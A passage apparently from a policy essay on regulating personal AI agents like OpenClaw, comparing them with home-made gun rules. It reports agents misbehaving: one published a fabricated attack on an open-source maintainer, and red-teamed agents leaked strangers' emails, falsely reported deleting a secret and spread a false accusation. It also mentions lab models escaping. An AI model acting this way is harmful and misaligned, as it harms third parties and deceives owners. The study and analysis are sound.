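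A licensing rule can amount to a ban on open weights without mentioning them. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, gives the example of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to maintain safeguards after release, which they cannot do on other people's copies.

Buytaert would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, and he explicitly excludes ordinary product failure, fraud and abuse, which account for most harm from household agents. A misdirected email or an unwanted purchase is a poor reason to restrict a model that millions of people use harmlessly. The case for restricting weights has to rest on much worse dangers, and it would be much the same if nobody ran a personal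 agent. According to Mozilla, the American government has considered a ban and decided against it for now.

### Who answers for a volunteer's agent

Supplier duties also need a supplier the law can hold responsible, and EU product law largely exempts volunteers. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. But the directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

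Supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges for it, or takes users' personal data in exchange and uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Supply by a non-profit normally isn't commercial. The OpenClaw Foundation and a volunteer who posts an agent on GitHub are therefore probably both outside the directive.

If a company builds a volunteer's agent into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the volunteer's code. A firm that sells access to a model could also be liable, because the directive covers software used over the internet, but the victim would have to show that the model itself was defective, and often it won't have been. If the fault lies in the free agent or in how the owner set it up, the victim can usually sue only the owner, under national negligence law, and the owner may be unable to pay.

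The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and the destruction of private data, but not for a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss. A stranger could have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but not if it leaked their medical details.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. From December 2027, commercial manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings and fix security flaws, which is close to what a rule on agent software would need. The Act mostly exempts free software that its makers don't monetise, but it places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities,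 but the authorities cannot fine them. Individual volunteers have no such duties. The OpenClaw Foundation plausibly counts as a steward, especially since OpenClaw 2.0 targets organisations.

### What happened to comma.ai

Regulatory pressure can also lead a supplier to release its product as a free download. In 2016 comma.ai, a start-up run by the hacker George Hotz, was about to sell the comma one, a $999 kit that would let owners add driver assistance to certain Honda and Acura cars. Fortune (2016) reported that on October 27 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, demanded information about the device and warned that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect.

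The letter asked fifteen questions and threatened to fine Hotz $21,000 a day if he missed the November 10 deadline. It asked him to delay the launch until he had answered but did not ask him to cancel it, according to The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016). He cancelled it the next day, writing that he would rather build technology than deal with "regulators and lawyers". Robohub commented that large carmakers could do much more of the testing needed to answer such questions than a tiny start-up.

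On November 30, 2016, comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, along with plans for a smartphone-based device to run it. The Truth About Cars' *Bypasses NHTSA, Releases Self-Driving Technology to the Public* (2016) describes a detailed assembly guide and software that could keep a car in its lane and adjust its speed. Openpilot supported two car models at first and now supports more than 250, and comma.ai sells hardware for it again. NHTSA does not appear to have stopped the software's release or the hardware sales.

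The letter kept one finished product off the market, but drivers still got similar technology by assembling it themselves. It is unclear whether this made the roads less safe. Hotz could also have chosen to answer the questions, and a single case can't show how most suppliers would react. Rules on gun kits and 3D printers raise a similar problem.

OpenClaw would be even harder to contain, because its code is already public and users don't have to build any hardware. If the foundation closed, existing copies would still work, but nobody would be responsible for updating them. A model company or payment firm can't escape its duties as easily by giving its product away, because it earns its money from a service it has to keep running. Heavy duties therefore suit those firms better than volunteers. Volunteers can reasonably be asked to ship safe defaults and fix known flaws, but they may quit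 if the law requires much more.

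## Whether the harms stay with the owner

An exemption for personal use is easiest to defend if an agent's mistakes mostly hurt the person who chose to run it. The case for putting some duty on owners or their suppliers is much stronger if those mistakes often hurt other people.

Some harms stay with the owner, who can lose files, passwords or money. Others fall on identifiable people, as when an agent defames them, leaks their letters or fills their inboxes. Still others are spread thinly across the public, as when criminals use a badly secured home computer to attack other machines, or when agents send a volunteer project more contributions than its volunteers can read.

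Most people will protect their own bank account without a law requiring it. They have less reason to protect a correspondent's medical details, and hardly any reason to keep their computer out of an attack they will never notice.

Harm can also spread from the owner to others. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes threats to an agent from threats through it. A thief who steals an owner's email password harms the owner, but can also read emails from everyone who has written to the owner.

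### The attack by MJ Rathbun

The best-documented case of a personal agent harming a stranger comes from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor contributions, so the volunteers required every contribution of new code to involve a human who understood the changes.

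An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The project had set the task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it.

The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, then published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own blog, with his name in the title. It had searched his past work and looked up personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. Willison independently described the exchange the day it became news. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

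With a reader's help, Shambaugh compiled a record of the account's public activity. The activity continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, because the operator could have sent the agent a message at any time.

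The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's account. Most of the operator's instructions were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down, but no instruction to attack anyone.

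Shambaugh, the target of the post, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He also lists evidence against the explanation he favours: nobody could verify the operator's story, the personality file might be fake, and the operator waited six days to come forward. Under all three explanations, the post hurt Shambaugh rather than the operator.

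An owner can follow good security advice and still leave strangers unprotected. The operator ran this agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

### What Shambaugh could do about it

At first, Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a correction. No company ran the agent, so none could shut it down. The operator left it running for six days after the attack, and the account became inactive only around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to stop it. He found some clues to the operator's identity but decided not to publish them. Anyone who wanted to sue would first have had to find out whom to sue, a problem that identifiers for agents are meant to solve.

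Shambaugh wrote his own account the same day. He was unusually well prepared, since he already knew how OpenClaw worked and had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post first.

The technology news site Ars Technica then made a similar mistake, covering the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and admitted the error within days, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The tool was probably a chatbot rather than an agent, and one pair of cases can't prove much. But both involved false statements about Shambaugh in the same week, and he got a prompt correction only from the organisation with an editor and a reputation to protect.

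The harm to the other matplotlib volunteers is more diffuse. PC Gamer describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code, some submitted by agents and some by people who copied it from a chatbot. Each contribution takes its sender almost no effort, but a volunteer has to spend time reading it. No single sender does enough damage to be worth suing, and a rule that covered only agents would miss the people who copy and paste.

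### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study from the same month, provides more examples. It tested six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, with email, a chat service, lasting memory and permission to run any command. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

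In many of these cases, the owner was the main victim. One agent had agreed to keep an outsider's secret. When pressed to delete the email that contained it, the agent wiped its own email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall. The agent also reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the online mailbox. An outsider also told the same agent and a second one to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days. The conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, which costs little, but nobody had set an end to it.

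Agents harmed people other than their owners in at least three cases. An agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails. An agent also wrote a public post that named six researchers without their consent. In a test after the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as the owner gave an agent a false and serious accusation against a made-up person. Within minutes, people on the agent's mailing list were asking about the urgent message they had received.

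The agents' caution was uneven. In another case, an agent refused a direct request for its owner's Social Security number, but then disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when it forwarded the email that contained them.

The agents also withstood some attacks, refusing to forge the sender of an email or alter stored messages and rejecting a long series of disguised instructions. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven failures and five such successes, but these counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Their aim was to show that serious failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. The agents also had far broader permissions than a careful owner would grant, and ran on early versions of OpenClaw with known bugs.

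The laboratory's agents hardly ever started projects of their own, even when told to act independently, and usually asked for detailed instructions. MJ Rathbun's operator had given the kind of explicit instruction those agents needed, telling the agent to create scheduled reminders for nearly everything and to manage them itself. An owner can evidently get an agent that never asks, so the laboratory's observation doesn't necessarily count against Shambaugh's 75%.

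### Counting exposed installations

If strangers can reach an installation over the internet, an attacker who gets in may be able to read the owner's passwords and use the machine against other people. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argues that this is a more immediate danger than agents acting on their own.

The internet-scanning firm Censys published an early count of these installations in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* reported two February counts by the security company SecurityScorecard. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks looked up Censys's data during an interview in late March. CyberDesserts (2026) also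 used Censys data in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*.

| Who counted | When (2026) | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 |
| SecurityScorecard, first count | Early February | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard, later count | By 12 February | More than 135,000 |
| Maor, from Censys data | Late March | Almost 500,000 |
| CyberDesserts, from Censys data | 31 March | 63,070 |

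The last two figures come from the same firm's data at about the same time, yet one is nearly eight times the other. CyberDesserts counted only machines that answered a probe that day and that Censys could identify as running OpenClaw. A looser search, perhaps one that included old records, could explain the higher number. So could double counting, since SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses. The lower figure is better documented, and CyberDesserts concludes from it that exposure had fallen sharply since February, partly because of repeated warnings. If so, many owners fixed the problem without being legally required to.

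An exposed installation may still have a password, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites scans that found just over 900 with no authentication. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that does research for the government, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control panels in January. The researcher could read the owners' credentials and give the agents commands.

Estimates of how many exposed installations have serious flaws also vary. Infosecurity Magazine gives SecurityScorecard's figure as 63%, while SecurityScorecard itself flagged 35.4%. The firm linked 549 of the 40,214 installations, or about 1.4%, to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories that researchers and users filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. Advisories report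 flaws rather than attacks, and more people look for flaws in a popular program.

These counts don't measure how many attackers got in or how many other people they harmed, and they don't separate households from companies. CyberDesserts found web servers on roughly half of the machines and databases on some, which suggests that many were rented servers rather than family laptops. Small businesses may well account for some of the exposure that people blame on hobbyists.

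### Counting malicious skills

Attackers can also get in through malicious skills. In late January, Koi Security began checking ClawHub, OpenClaw's main skill marketplace. It found that 341 of 2,857 skills, or about 12%, were malicious, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew.

Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, extended the investigation. By 5 February it had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills and also found that most came from a few large campaigns.

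Other figures use different standards. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports only 76 malicious skills, because its researchers confirmed each one by hand and ran out of time to check everything their scanner had flagged. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is usually an honest mistake, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of skills are malicious.

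The malicious skills in the large campaign stole passwords, keys to paid model services and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets, so the owners were harmed first. Nobody knows how many owners installed one, and the download figures are unreliable because the attackers inflated them.

These counts support duties on marketplaces more than duties on owners. Closing one account would have removed 57% of the skills Antiy found, though its holder could have opened another. A household that installs a popular-looking skill has no comparable way to protect itself.

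### When institutions' agents go wrong

Institutions' agents also had accidents in 2026. That summer's escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, including the break-in at Hugging Face, were more serious than a hostile blog post. A laboratory testing its strongest model has more capable software and more computing power than a hobbyist, and it sometimes has a reason to give an agent hacking tasks.

Institutions also hold more of other people's data in one place. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, a badly configured database exposed the records of more than 32,000 registered agents, including access keys and private messages, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*. The mistake was the service's, and the agents' owners could not have prevented it by being more careful with their own settings.

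There is little reason to think that companies' software is much safer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that companies often model their private agents on projects like OpenClaw or build them from the same code. Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the user's own machine and had the security that large organisations expect. A firm's main advantage is staff who can watch the agent and repair the damage.

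Institutional incidents seem easier to trace. Hugging Face could deal with a named company. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both laboratories how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to formally investigate both as soon as that month. MJ Rathbun's operator faced no similar inquiry.

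But an incident can be traced only if somebody notices it, and even Anthropic was late to find its own. A company with less expertise might miss one altogether, or notice it and keep quiet. Because only a few institutions disclose their accidents, institutions as a group may look more accident-prone or more careful than they are.

Deliberate attacks are a separate category. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The agency said they used existing methods, which had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks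 it had seen.

These attackers show that agents can seriously harm strangers, but they are poor evidence about ordinary owners. A criminal would not qualify for the EU's personal-use exemption and would ignore a duty to register. The agency's advice matters more for honest owners, because good practice would protect exposed home installations, which are easy targets.

It seems that institutions can cause larger accidents and that victims can usually trace them more easily. Nobody has a reliable count of either the accidents or the agents, so we don't know whether institutions cause fewer accidents per agent.

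### How small risks add up

A risk too small to worry any one owner can still matter to everyone else. If each personal agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of seriously harming someone other than its owner, most owners would never see an accident. But 500,000 such agents would cause about 500 accidents a year, or more than one a day.

The total depends on two numbers, the chance of an accident and the number of agents. The table multiplies some possible values for each.

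| Chance of seriously harming someone else, per agent per year | Accidents a year with 200,000 agents | Accidents a year with 2 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Measurements so far are consistent with every figure in the table. Courts could handle two accidents a year one at a time, so that number would hardly justify a new law. Two thousand a year would be a serious problem, especially if many of the victims couldn't find the owner.

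Even a very low rate of harm per run could produce the higher figures. An agent that runs every half hour runs 17,520 times a year. If one run in a million harmed an outsider, each agent would have about a 1.7% chance of doing so in a year. An owner would need to watch the agent for decades to notice a risk that small. Across 500,000 agents, the same rate would produce roughly 8,800 incidents a year, most of them probably minor, such as an email to the wrong person.

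Accidents may also come in clusters. Car accidents are mostly separate events, but a flaw in a new version of OpenClaw could affect every owner who installs it that week. An average of 500 accidents a year might mean 500 every year, or 5,000 in one year and none in the next nine. Liability law is poorly suited to the second pattern, because thousands of owners would have done nothing unusual and each could plausibly blame the software.

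The same arithmetic helps to compare households with institutions. If a bank's agent can read the records of a million customers and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking them all, it exposes an average of 1,000 people a year. A household agent that holds letters from 300 people, with the same risk, exposes an average of 0.3 people a year. It would take more than 3,300 household agents to match the bank, which is a good reason to inspect the bank first. But 500,000 household agents would match 150 such banks, so the household risk isn't negligible. The real chances surely differ, since the bank has security staff but is also a more attractive target.

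Some of the missing figures would be fairly easy to collect. Switching on the OpenClaw Foundation's anonymous count would give a better estimate of how many installations exist. Companies could report how many agents they run and how often those agents affect outsiders.

The number of people harmed by personal agents is much harder to find. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) preserves one of Shambaugh's posts, but the case is on record because he recognised an OpenClaw agent and had a blog where he could describe it. Someone who gets a strange email may never learn that an agent sent it. A survey of owners would miss many cases too, because owners who don't read the transcripts don't know whom their agents have upset.

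## Home-made guns and whether rules on private making can be enforced

Personal agents may harm enough strangers to justify a rule, but the rule will achieve little if people at home can ignore it. The United States has faced this problem with guns for half a century. Federal law regulates the gun business closely but mostly exempts people who make guns for themselves. For decades, so few people did this that the exemption hardly mattered.

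The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires many businesses that import, manufacture or deal in guns to get a federal licence, keep sales records and run background checks on buyers, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Manufacturers and importers must also mark each gun with a serial number, which helps police trace a gun from a crime scene to its first buyer.

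A person who may legally own a gun can generally make one for private use without any of this. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act, says the gun must be detectable by security scanners but usually needs no serial number, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). The line between private and commercial gun-making is much like the EU's line between personal and professional use of AI, because it depends on whether someone is running a business.

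### Kits and printers

In 1968, few individuals could afford the tools, materials and designs to make a reliable gun, but kits changed that. Federal law treats the frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, as a firearm in its own right. Giffords, a group that campaigns for gun control, explains that companies left this part slightly unfinished, advertised it as "80%" complete and argued that it was not yet a firearm. They could then sell it with the other parts of a gun, without a licence, serial number or background check.

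The work left to the buyer could be trivial. Finishing one frame sold by Polymer80 meant removing some plastic tabs and drilling a few holes. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the company's "Buy Build Shoot" kit turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

People can make a gun's frame with a 3D printer, though barrels are still hard to print. A basic printer costs under $200, according to Giffords. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* describes a convicted felon in Wisconsin who printed guns in his basement. Investigators suspected him of trading them for methamphetamine. One was a plastic .22 pistol that a certified airport metal detector did not detect. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

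Diversion means selling or supplying to others something made under a personal-use exemption. ATF reviewed 316 trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021 that involved home-made guns. In the cases where it knew how the guns had reached buyers, 62.5% involved unlicensed making and 63.9% involved private people dealing without a licence. About 32% of the traffickers whose background it knew were convicted felons, but 29% had no known criminal activity, so a background check would probably not have stopped them from buying a kit.

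### What the official count measures

Police can ask ATF to trace guns they recover. ATF's yearly count of home-made guns comes from these requests, although most of these guns have no serial number and can't be traced to a buyer. The count also includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. The last column excludes them.

| Year | Suspected home-made guns recovered and traced | Conversion devices among them | Remainder |
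|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | No figure | |
| 2018 | 2,648 | No figure | |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The total rose almost seventeenfold in six years, but ATF attributes part of the rise to police getting better at recognising and reporting home-made guns. It also thinks police hold many more that they never submitted. The true number is therefore probably higher than the count and has probably grown more slowly.

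Conversion devices distort the recent figures. The total barely changed in 2023, but excluding the devices, it fell by about 11%. That estimate is rough because ATF's figures are inconsistent. For 2022 and 2023 together, its breakdown by type lists 6,296 machine guns, machine-gun parts and conversion devices combined, but its separate count of conversion devices alone is 8,740.

State totals can be misleading. North Dakota's count rose from 17 in the five years to 2021 to 998 in the next two years. But the state had 980 traced conversion devices between 2019 and 2023. At most 17 of these could have been counted by 2021, so at least 963 of the 998 must have been conversion devices. A few large seizures could explain nearly the whole increase.

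Home-made guns are also a small share of the guns that police trace. *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* (Weingarten, 2025), published by a gun-rights group, puts the share at 5.4% in 2023. The problem is still serious, because ATF links home-made guns traced from 2017 to 2023 to about 1,692 homicide-related offences, including attempts. But ATF's report doesn't count printed guns separately, as ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) points out, so it can't show whether makers are moving from kits to printing.

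### The federal rule on kits

An ATF rule that took effect on August 24, 2022 treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can "readily" turn it into a working gun. The same test applies to unfinished frames and receivers. ATF considers factors such as the time, skill and equipment the work takes. Anyone who sells a kit that meets the test needs a licence and must add a serial number, keep records and check the buyer's background.

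The rule applies to sellers, so people can still make a gun from scratch without a licence. It doesn't cover raw material such as an unshaped block of metal. Giffords notes that the rule also doesn't stop an unlicensed person from selling a home-made gun without a background check. But a licensed dealer who takes one into stock must give it a serial number.

Gun companies and hobbyists sued before ATF could enforce the rule, arguing that the 1968 Act could never cover a kit or an unfinished frame. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in March 2025. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the government only had to show that the Act covered some of these products.

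Justice Gorsuch relied partly on ordinary language. He reasoned that a complete kit can be a "weapon" before assembly, just as people call an IKEA table a table before they put it together. He also pointed out that the Act expressly covers starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events. A person without special knowledge can convert a starter gun in less than an hour to fire bullets. Gorsuch concluded that if a starter gun is readily convertible, so is a kit that takes 21 minutes to assemble.

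The Court didn't decide how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the Act. Gorsuch compared the question to asking when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. The case concerned only what the Act allows, so the Court left open whether the rule violates the Constitution.

In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that it does. The plaintiffs were Defense Distributed, a company known for publishing designs for printable guns, and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. TechSpot reports that O'Connor found the eight-factor "readily" test too vague for people to know when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm.

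O'Connor also held that the rule violates the right to bear arms. Under the Supreme Court's current approach, a gun restriction must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. The government cited early laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor answered that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, while this rule is meant to help police trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them.

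NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, called the decision a "narrow but important win". The order protects Defense Distributed and the foundation's current and future members, but covers only certain Defense Distributed products. All3DP's *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means* confirms that O'Connor did not block the rule nationwide or strike down any state law. Other sellers still had to follow the rule, but they had a new argument for challenging it.

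### Did the rules reduce the number of guns?

The ATF count rose by 41% in 2022 but by only 1% in 2023, the first full calendar year after the federal rule took effect. At first sight, this slowdown is encouraging for the rule's supporters.

But a national total can't separate the federal rule's effect from those of other things that changed at about the same time. Several states tightened their own laws, and Polymer80 agreed in 2023 to stop selling kits in California without serial numbers and background checks, after Los Angeles sued it. O'Connor struck down the federal rule in the earlier case that summer, and it was briefly out of force until the Supreme Court restored it during the appeal. Kits that people had already bought could also turn up at crime scenes for years.

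Comparing states is a little more informative. Giffords counts seventeen states, plus the District of Columbia, with laws on unserialised guns. If those laws work, recoveries of these guns should have grown more slowly there. The table compares three of these states with three that are not on the list, using ATF's totals.

| State | State law, by Giffords' count | Average per year, 2017–21 | Average per year, 2022–23 | Growth |
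|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | 4,175 | 10,562 | 2.5 times |
| Maryland | Yes | 387 | 1,503 | 3.9 times |
| New York | Yes | 190 | 1,046 | 5.5 times |
| Pennsylvania | No | 290 | 1,271 | 4.4 times |
| Florida | No | 285 | 1,294 | 4.5 times |
| Texas | No | 250 | 1,325 | 5.3 times |

ATF itself gives California's earlier average as 5,218, but that appears to be the five-year total divided by four.

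California and Maryland had the slowest growth, which fits the idea that state laws help, but New York had the fastest. California also started from a much higher level, so slower growth there was likely anyway. Florida's figures include many conversion devices. Federal law already treated these as machine guns, and laws on kits were not designed to stop them. States also passed their laws in different years, some during the period in the table.

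These figures can't show that either the federal rule or the state laws caused recoveries to slow. A better study would track monthly recoveries of kit-built pistols in states that changed their laws at different times, and check whether each state's trend changed after its law took effect. Police would also need to report the guns the same way throughout.

### State bans and printers that refuse

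The stricter state laws require serial numbers on home-made guns, ban the sale of unserialised frames, or limit who may own such guns. Their big advantage for enforcement is that an officer who finds a gun can see whether it has a number, and a missing number is itself evidence of an offence. But the officer has to find the gun first, and by then somebody may already have used it.

California's legislators wanted to act earlier. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 2047* (2026) observed that printing a gun without a licence was already illegal but that there were "no true barriers" to doing it. The campaign group Everytown supported the bill, citing 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns found in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose.

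3D Printing Industry reports that under the bill, an algorithm would have to check each design file before a printer could start the job. The algorithm might compare the shape with a library of known gun parts and reject a close match.

New York acted first, with a law signed by its governor in May 2026 that will ban the sale of printers without such technology, except to buyers with state and federal gun-industry licences. The law also bans distributing gun design files, and possessing them with the intention of making guns without a licence, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026). The printer requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, and later if a group of experts finds that the technology isn't feasible yet. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, told ABC7 New York that the law could be "a complete game changer".

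California's governor signed AB 2047 on September 26, after legislators had weakened it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). An earlier version would have banned the sale of printers without the technology starting in December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the technology to make guns (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026). The final version has no fixed start date and does not include that crime.

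California's law requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, the department has two years to issue guidance or regulations. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, adds that existing printers are exempt.

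In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) calls the law "effectively neutered" because he believes no reliable standard is possible. Gun parts often have the same shape as harmless ones. If a printer accepted a model of a hand drill, he argues, people would design guns to look like drills.

3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts* reports similar objections from Michael Weinberg, who has written about 3D-printing policy for more than a decade and accepts that gun control is legitimate. He says most home printers lack the computing power to analyse a design, so they would have to send it to a server, which raises privacy problems and requires an internet connection. A user could get past a list of banned files by changing a dimension slightly. Many printers grew out of open-source projects, so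 their owners are used to replacing the built-in software and could remove the check.

Some people think detection is possible. An employee of Physna, which develops shape-comparison software, told the Associated Press that searching by shape is mature and ready to use. That would catch files with small changes, but it wouldn't stop an owner who replaces the printer's software. Others argue that a check would still deter casual users. The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, said "it's not going to work".

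False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed gun parts. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the check catches 95% of gun parts but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Out of a million jobs, it would stop 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. The real rates are unknown, but when the target is rare, even an accurate check mostly flags harmless cases.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

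Somebody has to make, store and ship a gun kit, so blocking one seller removes some of the supply. An agent's code is more like a gun design file, because anyone can copy it for free and removing one copy removes almost none of the supply. But agents are easier to control in one way, because a model company can still cut off an agent that is already in use, unless the owner runs an open-weight model at home. A kit seller has no power over a gun after the sale.

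Agents are also harder to recover than guns. Police can pick up a gun, count it and see that it has no serial number. An agent usually leaves behind only its effects on other people, such as a message or a deleted file. The best record of what it did is on the owner's computer, and the owner can delete it. MJ Rathbun's target could find the agent's posts but not its operator. A ban on unregistered agents would therefore be much harder to enforce than a ban on unserialised guns, and there would not be even a flawed yearly count of recoveries to judge the ban by.

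Guns have a narrow purpose, and legislators can describe the parts they want to restrict. An agent is more like the printer, because it uses the same email tool to book a dentist and to harass a stranger. Weinberg's argument that laws should target harmful conduct rather than general-purpose tools therefore applies well to agents. A model company that tried to block every risky email would face the same false alarms as a printer that blocks gun parts, probably with vaguer categories. The stakes are also lower for agents. A state may accept some blocked print jobs to prevent a shooting, but stopping one embarrassing mistake does not justify blocking thousands of ordinary emails.

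The Constitution probably gives legislators more freedom to regulate agents than guns, since the right to bear arms doesn't protect agents. Free speech is the likelier obstacle, mostly to rules on publishing code. In February 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on gun files, according to AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026). The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the challengers asked the Court in August to hear the case. Even if the ruling stands, it would be a weak basis for restricting agent software, because a court may well give more protection to a program with many lawful uses than to a file for making a gun.

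The rule on kit sellers is the part of gun law most worth copying. Suppose a company sells a small computer with OpenClaw installed, and the buyer only needs to paste in a code from a model company. The seller could argue that it supplies only a component and that the buyer completes the agent. Gorsuch's reasoning suggests asking how much work is left for an ordinary buyer. If that work takes five minutes, the seller should have the same duties as a company that sells a finished agent, such as providing secure default settings and security updates.

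O'Connor's ruling is a warning against writing such a rule as a test with eight factors. Lawyers can dispute each factor, and sellers will design products to fall just outside the test, as they did with "80%" frames. A legislator could instead list the features that matter, for example by covering anyone who sells, as a business, a product set up to let a model send messages, spend money or run commands. Sellers would then know whether the rule covered them without having to guess how "readily" a customer could finish the product.

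This would still miss a lot of personal agents. Many gun owners couldn't make a frame themselves, so they had to buy a kit from somebody. OpenClaw is already easy to install and free to download, so most of its users don't need a kit seller.

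## Amateur radio and whether a licence for hobbyists can work

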